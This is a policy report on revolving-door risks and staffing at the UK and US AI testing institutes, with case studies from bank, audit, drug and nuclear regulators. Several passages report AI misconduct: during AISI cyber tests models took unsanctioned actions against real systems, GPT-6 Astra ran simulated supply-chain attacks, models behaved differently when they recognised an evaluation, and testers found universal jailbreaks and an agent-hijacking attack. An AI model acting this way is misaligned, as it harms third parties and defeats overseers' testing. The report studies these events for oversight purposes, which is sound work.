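Deference is better documented at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which used to keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, why its supervisors had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. Beim's report described examiners who deferred to the banks, staff who feared contradicting their superiors, and a search for consensus that weakened criticisms. One supervisor told Beim's team that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. The report relied on interviews, so it doesn't measure how many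 findings the examiners softened, but the New York Fed commissioned it and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own failings.

The New York Fed then hired outside specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked in bank compliance, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs in late 2011. Segarra concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said that her superiors pressed her to change that finding. They dismissed her in May 2012, and she sued. In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts from about 46 hours of her secret recordings, in which colleagues seemed reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. A judge dismissed the case because the guidance she relied on was not a binding rule under the whistleblower law, so no court decided whether her superiors had been lenient.

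Segarra had come from the industry, but by her account her superiors at the regulator wanted a milder finding. If that is right, screening new recruits for ties to banks would not have helped. An examiner inside a firm needs to be able to record a disagreement where a manager cannot delete it.

### Government evaluators inside AI companies

The SAFE AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the bill on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service carried their release of a discussion draft on 2 December. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills would rely on independent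 verification organisations to do the testing.

Unlike today's AI institutes, embedded evaluators would have a legal right to be in the lab, so they would not need its goodwill to get access and could test models it uses only internally. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also promises civil penalties for violations.

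But these evaluators would spend their days among lab employees who earn two or three times as much and could become their colleagues. The New York Fed's bank examiners were in the same position, and its legal powers, which AI institutes lack, were not enough to prevent deference.

Staffing would also be difficult. If the Commerce Department's testing centre placed two evaluators at each of five labs and brought them back to headquarters for two years after each two-year posting, it would need 20 people. That is nearly half of the 43 or so that its estimated budget for fiscal 2026 could pay for if it bought no computing power. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill at the start of 2027, they would take effect in mid-2028. The delay would give the centre time to recruit, but the labs would release many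 more models in the meantime.

### How KPMG obtained its regulator's inspection lists

The PCAOB inspects a sample of each large firm's audits every year and keeps the choice secret until shortly before the inspection. KPMG, which had done badly in these inspections, hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB inspections official, in 2015. He brought confidential files with him, including a list of KPMG audits that the regulator planned to inspect. Cynthia Holder, who was still at the PCAOB, passed Sweet more information and then joined KPMG herself. Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB employee, who had missed a promotion, gave Holder later inspection lists and sent her his CV.

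KPMG staff used the lists to review and improve the files of the chosen audits before the inspectors saw them. The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner learned of it and reported it. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC over the scheme and over cheating by its staff on training exams.

Sweet and Holder shared secrets with their new employer, whereas Wada shared them while still in office and hoping for a job, as in the rent-seeking hypothesis. In *Captured*, POGO sees a deeper problem in the PCAOB's board, where the law reserves seats for accountants and so builds in a revolving door. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) describes research by the accounting scholar Maex which suggests that audit firms may do better work when they hire former regulators. It recommends exchanges with firmer rules, such as the SEC fellowships,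 over a ban on moves.

Six people faced criminal charges, mainly for fraud, and a jury convicted Wada and a KPMG partner in 2019. But in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in a separate case that a health agency's confidential plans were not property under the fraud laws, which undermined the legal theory behind those convictions. American law protects a lab's secrets more clearly than an institute's. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without authority, but it does not cover the government's own unclassified testing plans.

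### What an AI evaluator could pass on

An AI institute's equivalent of the inspection list is the set of tests it plans to run. Suppose there are 100 ways to get dangerous help from a model and the testers have time to try ten. If the lab knows which ten, it can block those and leave the other 90 working, and the testers will find no problem.

A leaked test can do damage for longer than a leaked inspection list, which is useless once the inspection is over. An institute may use the same questions for several generations of models, and a lab that has the questions can train each new model on them. It might do this without meaning to cheat, because a former tester who now builds the lab's internal safety tests will naturally copy ideas that worked well in government.

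Evaluators also know things about one lab that would help another. They may know what an unreleased model can do that no rival's model can, roughly how the lab trained it, and when it will come out. Just learning that something is possible can tell a competitor where to direct its computing power. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could pass on such tacit knowledge by accident. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Several labs may well choose the same firms, which could increase the risk.

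Secondees from AI labs are the hardest case for confidentiality, because they will return to a lab that competes with the others. Rival labs might reasonably refuse to show an unreleased model to a team that includes a secondee. Most AI institutes depend on voluntary access, so even a suspected leak could prevent a test.

### Safeguards for shared staff

The most direct evidence is on recusal, which means keeping people away from matters that involve a former employer. It suggests that the usual rules are too narrow and too short. In their first year, SEC reviewers had a 3% chance of reviewing a company that their old firm had audited, according to the McCombs School of Business, but in their second year the chance was 25%. Random assignment would also produce 25% if four firms audited equal numbers of companies, so the SEC seems to have stopped separating reviewers from their old firms'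 clients after a year. Yet the effect was strongest in the first three to five years. A longer recusal would be difficult at the SEC, where 76% of the reviewers had links to one of the four biggest audit firms, and Toynbee doubts that the agency has enough staff to apply a fixed cut-off.

Recusing lab secondees from work on their own employer protects against leniency but increases the risk to other labs' secrets. Someone from Google DeepMind who may not test its models will spend the secondment testing those of OpenAI and Anthropic, then return to DeepMind. To guard against both risks, an institute would have to keep secondees away from all unreleased models. They could still build the systems that run tests safely, or teach elicitation on models already on sale. The SEC and PCAOB make a similar compromise by putting their fellows in offices that advise on accounting and standards. This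 arrangement leaves some of the secondee's most valuable skill unused, and the only support for it is existing practice.

The case for rotation is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* followed the same pairs of audit firms and clients over time and found no evidence that audit quality changed as the relationship went on. Earlier comparisons were misleading because pairs that stayed together longer already differed at the start. The study covers private auditors paid by their clients, and an audit firm can change its team without losing the client, so the findings do not settle how long a government inspector should stay at one site. The NRC's seven-year limit is supported only by practice.

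Rotating evaluators between labs also exposes each lab's secrets to more people. If ten evaluators worked in five pairs, each permanently attached to a different lab, only two of them would know any one lab's plans. If every pair moved to a new lab every two years, all ten would know something about every lab after eight years. Rotating each evaluator between one lab and headquarters avoids this, but requires more staff.

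A government can also pay borrowed staff itself, so that the home employer cannot stop their salary. The best evidence for this is a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from pay. It also studied independent auditors, not people on loan, whose home employer could still reward them later.

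Charnock and colleagues recommend logs of who opened which file, accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each evaluator needs, and rooms at the lab where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. These measures are common in other industries, but the support for them comes more from practice than from measured results. In the KPMG case, a partner at the firm revealed the leak, not the PCAOB's own controls. A log would have helped only if someone at the PCAOB had checked why staff were opening lists they did not need.

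Logs can't record what a person remembers, so when a tester leaves for a lab, an institute can assume that the lab may learn the tests that person knew, and replace the most important ones before it examines that lab's next model. This takes a lot of work, especially for tests that took specialists months to write, and the work grows with every departure. An institute that divided its tests among separate teams would have fewer to replace each time, but its staff would learn less from one another.

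## What the institutes' published tests show about the quality of oversight

AISI's published test results give some evidence on whether its staff find real problems, report them truthfully and get them acted on. CAISI used to publish its results too, but has stopped.

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system tested. Because the testers always got through, they also compared how much effort it took. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as those of another model released within six months of it. These results depend on the testers' skill, since a less skilled team would have found both models harder to break.

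### A simulated company network

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, known as cyber ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

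AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off. One was a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested between 10 and 13 November. AISI published the results in December.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

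The models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

AISI also disclosed facts that make the result less alarming. The simulated company had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards that are on for the public.

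The test had less effect on the lab's actions. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, but OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model about two weeks earlier. The clearest response came from the NCSC, which told organisations to reassess their defences.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Two models have solved it in every completed run, so AISI can use it to rank them only by time and cost, not to measure how much harder a network they could break into. AISI already needs a harder range after five months of skilled work.

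Zero Energy is also weak evidence about the effect of losing experienced staff. AISI ran the November test after its chief technology officer had stepped down to a part-time role and its chief scientist had left. But most of the five months it spent building the range probably came before those changes, so any damage to its work might appear only in the next range.

### Safeguard tests and the fixes that followed

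OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a lab fixing what government testers found. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people misuse biology. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance, and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past the safeguards on many requests. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again.

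AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain the classifiers that detect harmful content. AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have caught a real attacker.

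This is the company's own account, and a lab has little reason to publicise a report it ignored. Still, the fixes are specific, and they fit the human capital hypothesis better than the rent-seeking one. Any testers who hoped to work at OpenAI had good reason to impress the engineers they met each week.

CAISI did similar work that summer on ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Its staff found two flaws that could let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. They first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

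If CAISSI's testers had stopped at their first conclusion, they would have reported two bugs as harmless, and nobody could have shown that they had been lenient. A tester's motives probably matter most in deciding whether to keep testing, and published reports seldom show that decision.

In a later test of GPT-5.5, AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden hacking advice for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked, so AISI could not tell the public that the model was now safe from that attack.

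### When the tests themselves went wrong

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during AISI's own cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). In one case described by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a public service to connect a server inside the test to the internet. The server held attack code, but the setup did not work.

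AISI identified the activity on 28 July, after its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It disclosed the incident a week later and changed its testing procedures. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and remaining work. The incident is evidence against AISI's ability to contain the models it tests. The prompt disclosure is good evidence that AISI reports truthfully, because the news embarrassed it as well as the labs.

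AISI then tested the same behaviour more safely. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test in which language models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could affect a real system. The testers ran it before the model's release, with its cyber classifiers off, and asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

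GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Such supply-chain attacks reach victims through software they trust. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports lower rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

A simulation may not predict what a model would do on a real network. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or worse because it thought nothing was at stake. The comparison with earlier models is more reliable than the 29.2% figure, provided all the models were about equally likely to recognise the simulation.

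### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "no reliable evidence" shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

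Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and AISI said the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Tasks become nearly three times as long in a year if they double every eight months, and more than five times as long if they double every five.

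AISI's letter told the Prime Minister that the labs' safety techniques might fail, which an institute that only wanted to please the labs would hardly have done. The letter shows that AISI will give ministers bad news, but it is weaker evidence that AISI would criticise a particular lab whose models it wanted to keep testing. The passages Burnham read to MPs concerned the whole industry, so no lab had a special reason to take offence. Burnham also said that some people in the labs were worried themselves and thought governments should intervene, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

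Burnham published the letter the next day and set out four principles for an international agreement. One principle was that independent experts, perhaps based inside the labs, should check how developers manage risks. AISI had the attention of the head of government, though the principles do not give it any new power.

### CAISSI's silence and its new link to the White House

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the American centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. In November the Associated Press reported, in an article carried by ABC News, that CAISSI's officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who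 spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics worry that the White House could politicise judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working more closely with the president's office could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

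Both views are plausible. Burnham's response to AISI's letter shows how quickly a warning can reach the head of government when testers have access to him. But Burnham made the letter public. If CAISI sent the White House a similar warning and officials ignored it, the public might never know.

In August 2026 the Commerce Department removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to a letter from Senator Wyden's office (2026). In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that the department had also dropped commitments to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration. They were mainly concerned about census and economic data, but the department also contains NIST, CAISSI's parent agency. This doesn't show that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding, but staff who wanted to resist such a change would have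 one fewer rule to cite.

After CAISI found flaws in OpenAI's products, the company asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That does not fit the idea that labs always want a weak overseer, though a lab might also support a voluntary tester hoping to avoid a regulator.

### What voluntary access can and cannot do

AISI has no statutory powers, so a lab can refuse a test or withdraw its cooperation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

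Critics object that an institute cannot be independent of the labs, however honest its staff, if it may go easy on them to keep its access. They also object that a lab with something to hide can decline to be tested. Voluntary testing can also make the most cooperative lab look the worst. The Zero Energy results cover only three OpenAI models, although AISI expects to test other labs' models in future. A reader might conclude that OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous, when other labs' models might do just as well on the same range.

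Labs can also limit what the public learns from an outside test. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham said he was talking to the labs, including Anthropic, but did not address the redactions.

Supporters of voluntary access reply that it has produced findings that regulators elsewhere lack. In the 2025 safeguard tests, OpenAI built special configurations for AISI and let its engineers discuss problems with the testers every week. A law can require a company to provide a model and answer questions, but that sort of help is harder to require. A company that expects a fine may also show an inspector as little as it can.

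The reply is convincing for problems that a lab wants to fix. Jailbreaks embarrass OpenAI, so it gains when someone finds them before a criminal does. Voluntary access would face a harder test if AISI found a danger that a lab could remove only by delaying a profitable model. The lab might then dispute the finding or restrict AISI's access next time, and AISI could do little except tell ministers. If AISI had a legal right to test but normally worked by cooperation, it would keep most of the benefits and labs would find it harder to withdraw.

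### Parliament's wait for a meeting

When an institute cannot publish everything it knows, legislators are among the few outsiders who can question its staff. In July 2026, Byrne's committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the request had not been confirmed until that week, almost two months later. AISI had then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting and committee members were unavailable. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September and copied the letter to the minister for AI.

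The delay coincided with a change of director and the aftermath of the July incident, so AISI may have been overstretched, and it does not show whether the tests were good. But AISI's published work gives the public only partial information, and two months is a long wait when AISI says capabilities are doubling in under five months.

### Why the British and American records do not isolate staffing

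The two institutes differ in too many ways to credit AISI's better public record to its well-paid technical staff. AISI has about eight times CAISSI's budget. Its remit includes broad research on safeguards and alignment, while CAISSI concentrates on voluntary agreements and national-security tests. AISI changed directors in an orderly way, while CAISSI has lost two directors this year and has no permanent one. The British government published AISI's warning, while the American government reportedly ordered CAISSI to stop publishing.

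Rost faced the same difficulty when comparing six arrangements for governing AI, including AISI. Oversight looked weaker where the AI was more capable, but those arrangements also tended to have weaker institutions. Rost concluded that six cases could suggest patterns but not show what caused them, and a comparison of only two is even weaker evidence.

Both institutes also recruited early technical leaders who had worked at OpenAI, so hiring from the labs cannot by itself explain why one publishes and the other does not.

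Comparing CAISI with its own past is more informative. In 2025, with a small budget, its staff found a serious flaw in a leading product, and OpenAI described it publicly. By mid-2026 the centre had stopped publishing its findings. Losing staff may have made its tests worse, but the reported order to stop publishing is enough to explain the silence. Its testers, whatever their background, can no longer impress the labs or the public with published findings.

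### A record that would allow a test

An institute could find out whether its staff's backgrounds affect their work by keeping a confidential record of every evaluation. For each tester, the record would list past employers, when the tester left them, any shares held and, later, the tester's next job. For each test, it would list the hours spent, the access the lab gave, the problems found and the lab's response. Someone who did not know who had found a problem would rate its severity. The institute would also keep the testers' draft, so that an auditor could compare it with the published report and see whether a manager had softened the findings.

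Suppose the record showed the following numbers of serious problems found per 100 hours of testing.

| Testers | Lab A's models | Other labs' models |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees of lab A | 3 | 6 |
| Everyone else | 5 | 6 |

Lab A's former employees do as well as their colleagues when testing other labs' models, so they do not lack skill. Their colleagues also find fewer problems in lab A's models than in the rest, so those models seem a little safer. But the former employees find two fewer problems in them than their colleagues do. They might be going easy on old friends, or they might share the blind spots of the people who built the models. The table does not show which explanation is right, but either would be a good reason to have someone else test lab A's models.

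The comparison is fair only if the institute does not give former employees the easiest parts of lab A's models to test. Assigning testers partly at random would help, much as the patent office assigns applications to examiners.

Such a record would take years to be useful. AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 produced about a dozen reports. An institute that ran four such projects a year would produce about 50, and if former employees of the lab under test did a tenth of the work, they should account for about five. Suppose they produced only three. If problems turn up independently of one another, chance alone would lead to three or fewer in about one year in four. If the shortfall continued for five years, they would have produced 15 reports instead of 25, and chance would lead to a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

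Planting known flaws in models would measure testers' skill faster, much as test samples do in forensic laboratories. But a tester who wanted to please a lab might still try hard to find a planted flaw and stop early on a real one, unless the two looked the same.

The record should also include problems that the testers missed and others found after a model's release. If AISI had logged these from the beginning, it could already look back on more than 30 models. It would not need to publish its testers' names. If AISI agreed to a meeting, a parliamentary committee could see the totals in private.

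## How small countries have regulated what they could not assess alone

Few governments could assemble a testing staff the size of AISI's, but many have faced a similar shortage of experts with older technologies. Singapore approves medicines that bigger agencies have already assessed. The United Arab Emirates set up a nuclear regulator when it had no reactors and few people who had worked on one. Euro-area countries lend supervisors to joint teams that oversee the largest banks. All of them borrowed expertise, and how well that worked depended largely on what they could still do themselves.

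### Medicines in Singapore

Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) can check a foreign agency's work on a new drug instead of repeating it. Its six reference agencies are the FDA, the European Medicines Agency and the regulators of Australia, Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Under HSA's *Verification evaluation route for new drug application*, at least two of them must have fully approved the drug after a complete independent assessment. The company names one as its primary reference, and that agency's approval must be less than three years old. A drug does not qualify if any regulator has rejected it over safety or efficacy, or approved it only on appeal.

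The company must hand over the primary agency's assessment reports, unredacted and unedited. These cover the questions the agency asked and how it judged the answers, so Singapore's reviewers can see where the agency had doubts and what settled them. The company also submits its manufacturing documents and full reports of the main clinical trials, but not the animal studies. If the foreign reports are incomplete, the company must withdraw its application, loses its fee and has to apply again by a slower route.

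HSA still makes its own assessment where local conditions could change the balance of benefit and risk. The value of a vaccine or an antibiotic, for example, depends on which infections are common in Singapore and how its doctors treat them.

The verification route takes 60 working days, according to the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Exclusion of Regional Regulatory Authorities as HSA Reference Agencies* (2026). HSA has traditionally allowed 180 working days for an abridged review, which requires one foreign approval, and 270 for a full one. Before any review begins, HSA screens the application, which took 35.4 working days on average for new drugs accepted between October 2025 and March 2026 (HSA, *Mean applicant screening response time*, 2026). Screening and verification therefore take about 19 weeks, plus the time the company needs to answer questions. Patients wait longer, because the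 company cannot use the route until two other agencies have finished their reviews.

A member of parliament had asked the ministry why the Japanese and South Korean regulators were not reference agencies. The ministry replied that companies usually file first with the six reference agencies, that HSA already works jointly with them, and that their full reports are available in English. HSA is now discussing closer cooperation with Japan and South Korea. South Korea's regulator had already passed the World Health Organization's assessment, so its absence from the list probably has more to do with access to its reasoning than with doubts about its competence.

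### Switzerland and the shared review

Article 13 of the Swiss medicines law (*Federal Act of 15 December 2000 on Medicinal Products and Medical Devices*, droit-bilingue.ch, 2000) requires the regulator, Swissmedic, to consider tests done for approval in a country with equivalent controls. Swissmedic can then make a reduced assessment. The Swiss approval must describe whom the drug is for in the same words as the foreign one, so a company cannot use a foreign approval for one group of patients to get a quick Swiss approval for another. Swissmedic also usually carries over any of the foreign agency's conditions that the company has not yet met.

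In both countries the company decides which foreign agency to cite. Swissmedic's *Guidance Article 13 TPA* (2022) defines the reference authority as one that has already approved the product and that the applicant cites. A company with several approvals could therefore pick the most lenient agency. Singapore limits this by asking for two approvals and excluding drugs that another regulator has rejected.

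Switzerland also shares reviews while they are under way. Of the 40 new active substances that Swissmedic authorised in 2025, ten went through one of two international schemes, up from eight the year before, according to *Benchmarking 2025* (2026), a study by Interpharma, the Swiss drug industry's association. The schemes are Project Orbis, which the FDA leads for cancer drugs, and the Access Consortium of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK.

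A company that wants an Access review sends the same scientific data to at least two of the five agencies. With three agencies, one might review manufacturing quality, another the animal studies and another the clinical trials. Each then checks the others' reports and handles its own country's paperwork and labelling. The Access Consortium's *Operational Procedures* (2021), updated in June 2025, set the following timetable for a standard application.

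| Stage | Calendar days |
|---|---|
| Each agency reviews its part and drafts questions | 90 |
| The agencies check one another's reports | 25 |
| They agree a joint list of questions | 5 |
| The company answers | 30 or 60 |
| The agencies assess the answers | 25 |
| They check one another's conclusions | 15 |
| They finalise the reports | 5 |
| Second round of questions, if needed | 30 |
| Total | 225 to 255 |

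Each agency then makes its own decision, and a refusal by one does not bind the others. If they cannot agree about a problem in the data, any of them can ask for more information and review it further. In 2022–2023, all five agencies approved the first two drugs that companies had submitted to all of them, according to International Pharma's *CPHI Milan newsletter*.

Suppose a full review of each of the three parts takes 100 days of staff time and checking someone else's review takes 20. An agency working alone would spend 300 days. In a three-way review it would spend 140, on one full review and two checks. But it would still need people who understood all three subjects, since someone who has never reviewed a clinical trial would struggle to find the weak point in another agency's review of one. Sharing reviews reduces the number of specialists an agency needs in each field more than the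 number of fields it must cover.

### The World Health Organization's grades

A government choosing which medicines regulators to rely on can consult the World Health Organization (WHO), which rates countries' regulatory systems as a whole with a tool it launched in 2016. To be considered for listing, a regulator must reach maturity level 3, which Devex's *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits* describes as a "stable, well-functioning" and integrated system. The WHO then evaluates how the regulator performs in practice. Regulators that pass become WHO Listed Authorities for the functions they asked the WHO to examine (WHO (2025)).

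The first three medicine regulators to become WHO-Listed Authorities were those of Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland (Citeline, *First Three Medicine Regulators Gain 'WHO-Listed Authority' Status*). Two of the three regularly use other agencies' reviews, so a regulator can rely on others and still earn the best grade. By August 2025 the list covered 39 agencies (PAHO, *WHO designates new WHO-Listed Authorities*, 2025). It is meant partly for regulators that lack the resources to do everything themselves (EMA, *European medicines network designated as WHO listed authority*).

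WHO's grades for regulators can go out of date. RAPS's *WHO drafts policy on designating regulators* describes a draft policy under which a listing normally lasts at least five years unless something changes for the worse. Someone has to notice the change, and WHO acknowledged in its 2025 annual report that its department for regulation had faced disruption to its funding and long-term planning that year. A listing also covers a regulatory system, and a good system can still produce a poor review of a particular drug.

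### Building a nuclear regulator in the United Arab Emirates

The UAE needed more than a foreign approval for its first nuclear power station, because a regulator has to supervise a reactor for decades after licensing it. In 2009 it created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), with powers over the design, siting, construction, operation and closure of nuclear plants (ENEC's *Nuclear Regulation*). Experienced regulators from abroad filled many of its early posts. Its first head, William Travers, had been the most senior staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

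The UAE bought four reactors of a South Korean design that South Korea's regulator had already reviewed for two reactors at home, Shin Kori 3 and 4. FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, took account of that review and concentrated on the differences, such as the desert site and the warmer seawater available for cooling. In 2013, South Korean authorities discovered that a supplier had used forged test results for safety cables, including some for Shin Kori 3 and 4. A design review could not have revealed the forgery, so the episode was a good argument for FANR to have its own inspectors check the parts that arrived in the UAE.

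Christer Viktorsson, director general of the UAE's nuclear regulator, FANR, says in *Emirati Nuclear Experts leading UAE's future nuclear energy* (2021) that training Emiratis to take over was a priority from the start. He has also said that FANR can't easily hire nuclear experts from outside and has to train its own staff. Khaleej Times' *Young Emirati experts ensure future of nuclear energy sector* describes a 25-week course on the Barakah plant and its systems, and a development programme for new graduates.

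Emiratis made up 62% of FANR's staff in 2016, seven years after it began, according to Gulf News' *Emiratis make up majority of nuclear regulator's workforce*. Later figures come from Emirates 24/7 for 2018, TRENDS MENA's *Emiratis make up 74% of Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation workforce* for 2022, and Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). The last column below is calculated from the other two.

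| Year | Staff | Emirati share | Foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | 82 |
| 2022 | 248 | 74% | 64 |
| February 2026 | 245 | 79% | 51 |

The total number of staff barely changed, so Emiratis were replacing foreigners, but slowly. After 17 years, about 50 foreign staff remained, and 22% of inspectors were still foreign. FANR had time because building a nuclear plant takes years. It did not license the first reactor to operate until 2020.

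The percentages count administrators as well as engineers, and they measure nationality rather than skill. FANR also faces a version of the revolving door, because the company that runs Barakah is the country's only nuclear operator and the obvious alternative employer for anyone FANR trains.

### The European Central Bank's joint teams

Since November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks. Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and staff from national supervisors, which is meant to combine the national supervisors' knowledge of local banks with an outsider's distance. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, found 129 such teams when it examined the system in 2016.

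The ECB aimed to supply a quarter of the teams' staff and have national authorities supply the rest. It had budgeted for 403 of its own posts, which implied 1,209 national ones. National authorities committed 1,005 in October 2013 but only 834 by June 2014. The ECB explained that the earlier figure included some people who worked outside the teams, but the June figure was still almost a third short of the target. Four months after the teams started, the ECB departments responsible for them asked for 117 more posts.

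The ECB had little control over the staff it borrowed. It could reject people the national authorities offered but had no formal way to ask for more, and the authorities could reassign their staff at any time. The auditors also found that ECB staff led only 12% of on-site inspections at these banks and that national authorities supplied 92% of the inspectors, according to EU Reporter.

The coordinator who runs a team should generally not come from the bank's home country. Yet 18 of the 123 coordinators did, mostly at smaller banks, whose teams also had the fewest ECB staff to counterbalance them. Teams for the biggest banks averaged nearly 12 ECB staff, while some smaller banks' teams had about two. The ECB planned to replace the 18 by mid-2017 and to rotate coordinators and its other team members every three to five years.

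Staff shortages persisted. In 2023 the auditors reported that nine of 22 national supervisors were not providing enough staff and that the ECB had decided not to add any of its own, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). Investment Officer's *EU Court of Auditors notes ECB failings in bank supervision* adds that the ECB consistently set capital requirements for the riskiest banks at the bottom of its own range. The audit does not establish that understaffing caused this, and an agency can also have the power to be strict but choose not to use it.

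### Why American state examiners were more lenient

American banking offers a better test of how local and central supervisors differ. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studies state-chartered banks, which both a state banking department and a federal agency supervise. After a 1994 law, the two alternated examinations of most of these banks, which took place every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. Because the rotation followed a fixed schedule, a bank could not choose the more lenient examiner in a bad year.

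Each bank examination ends with a score from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. The average bank's score therefore worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. During periods of federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital.

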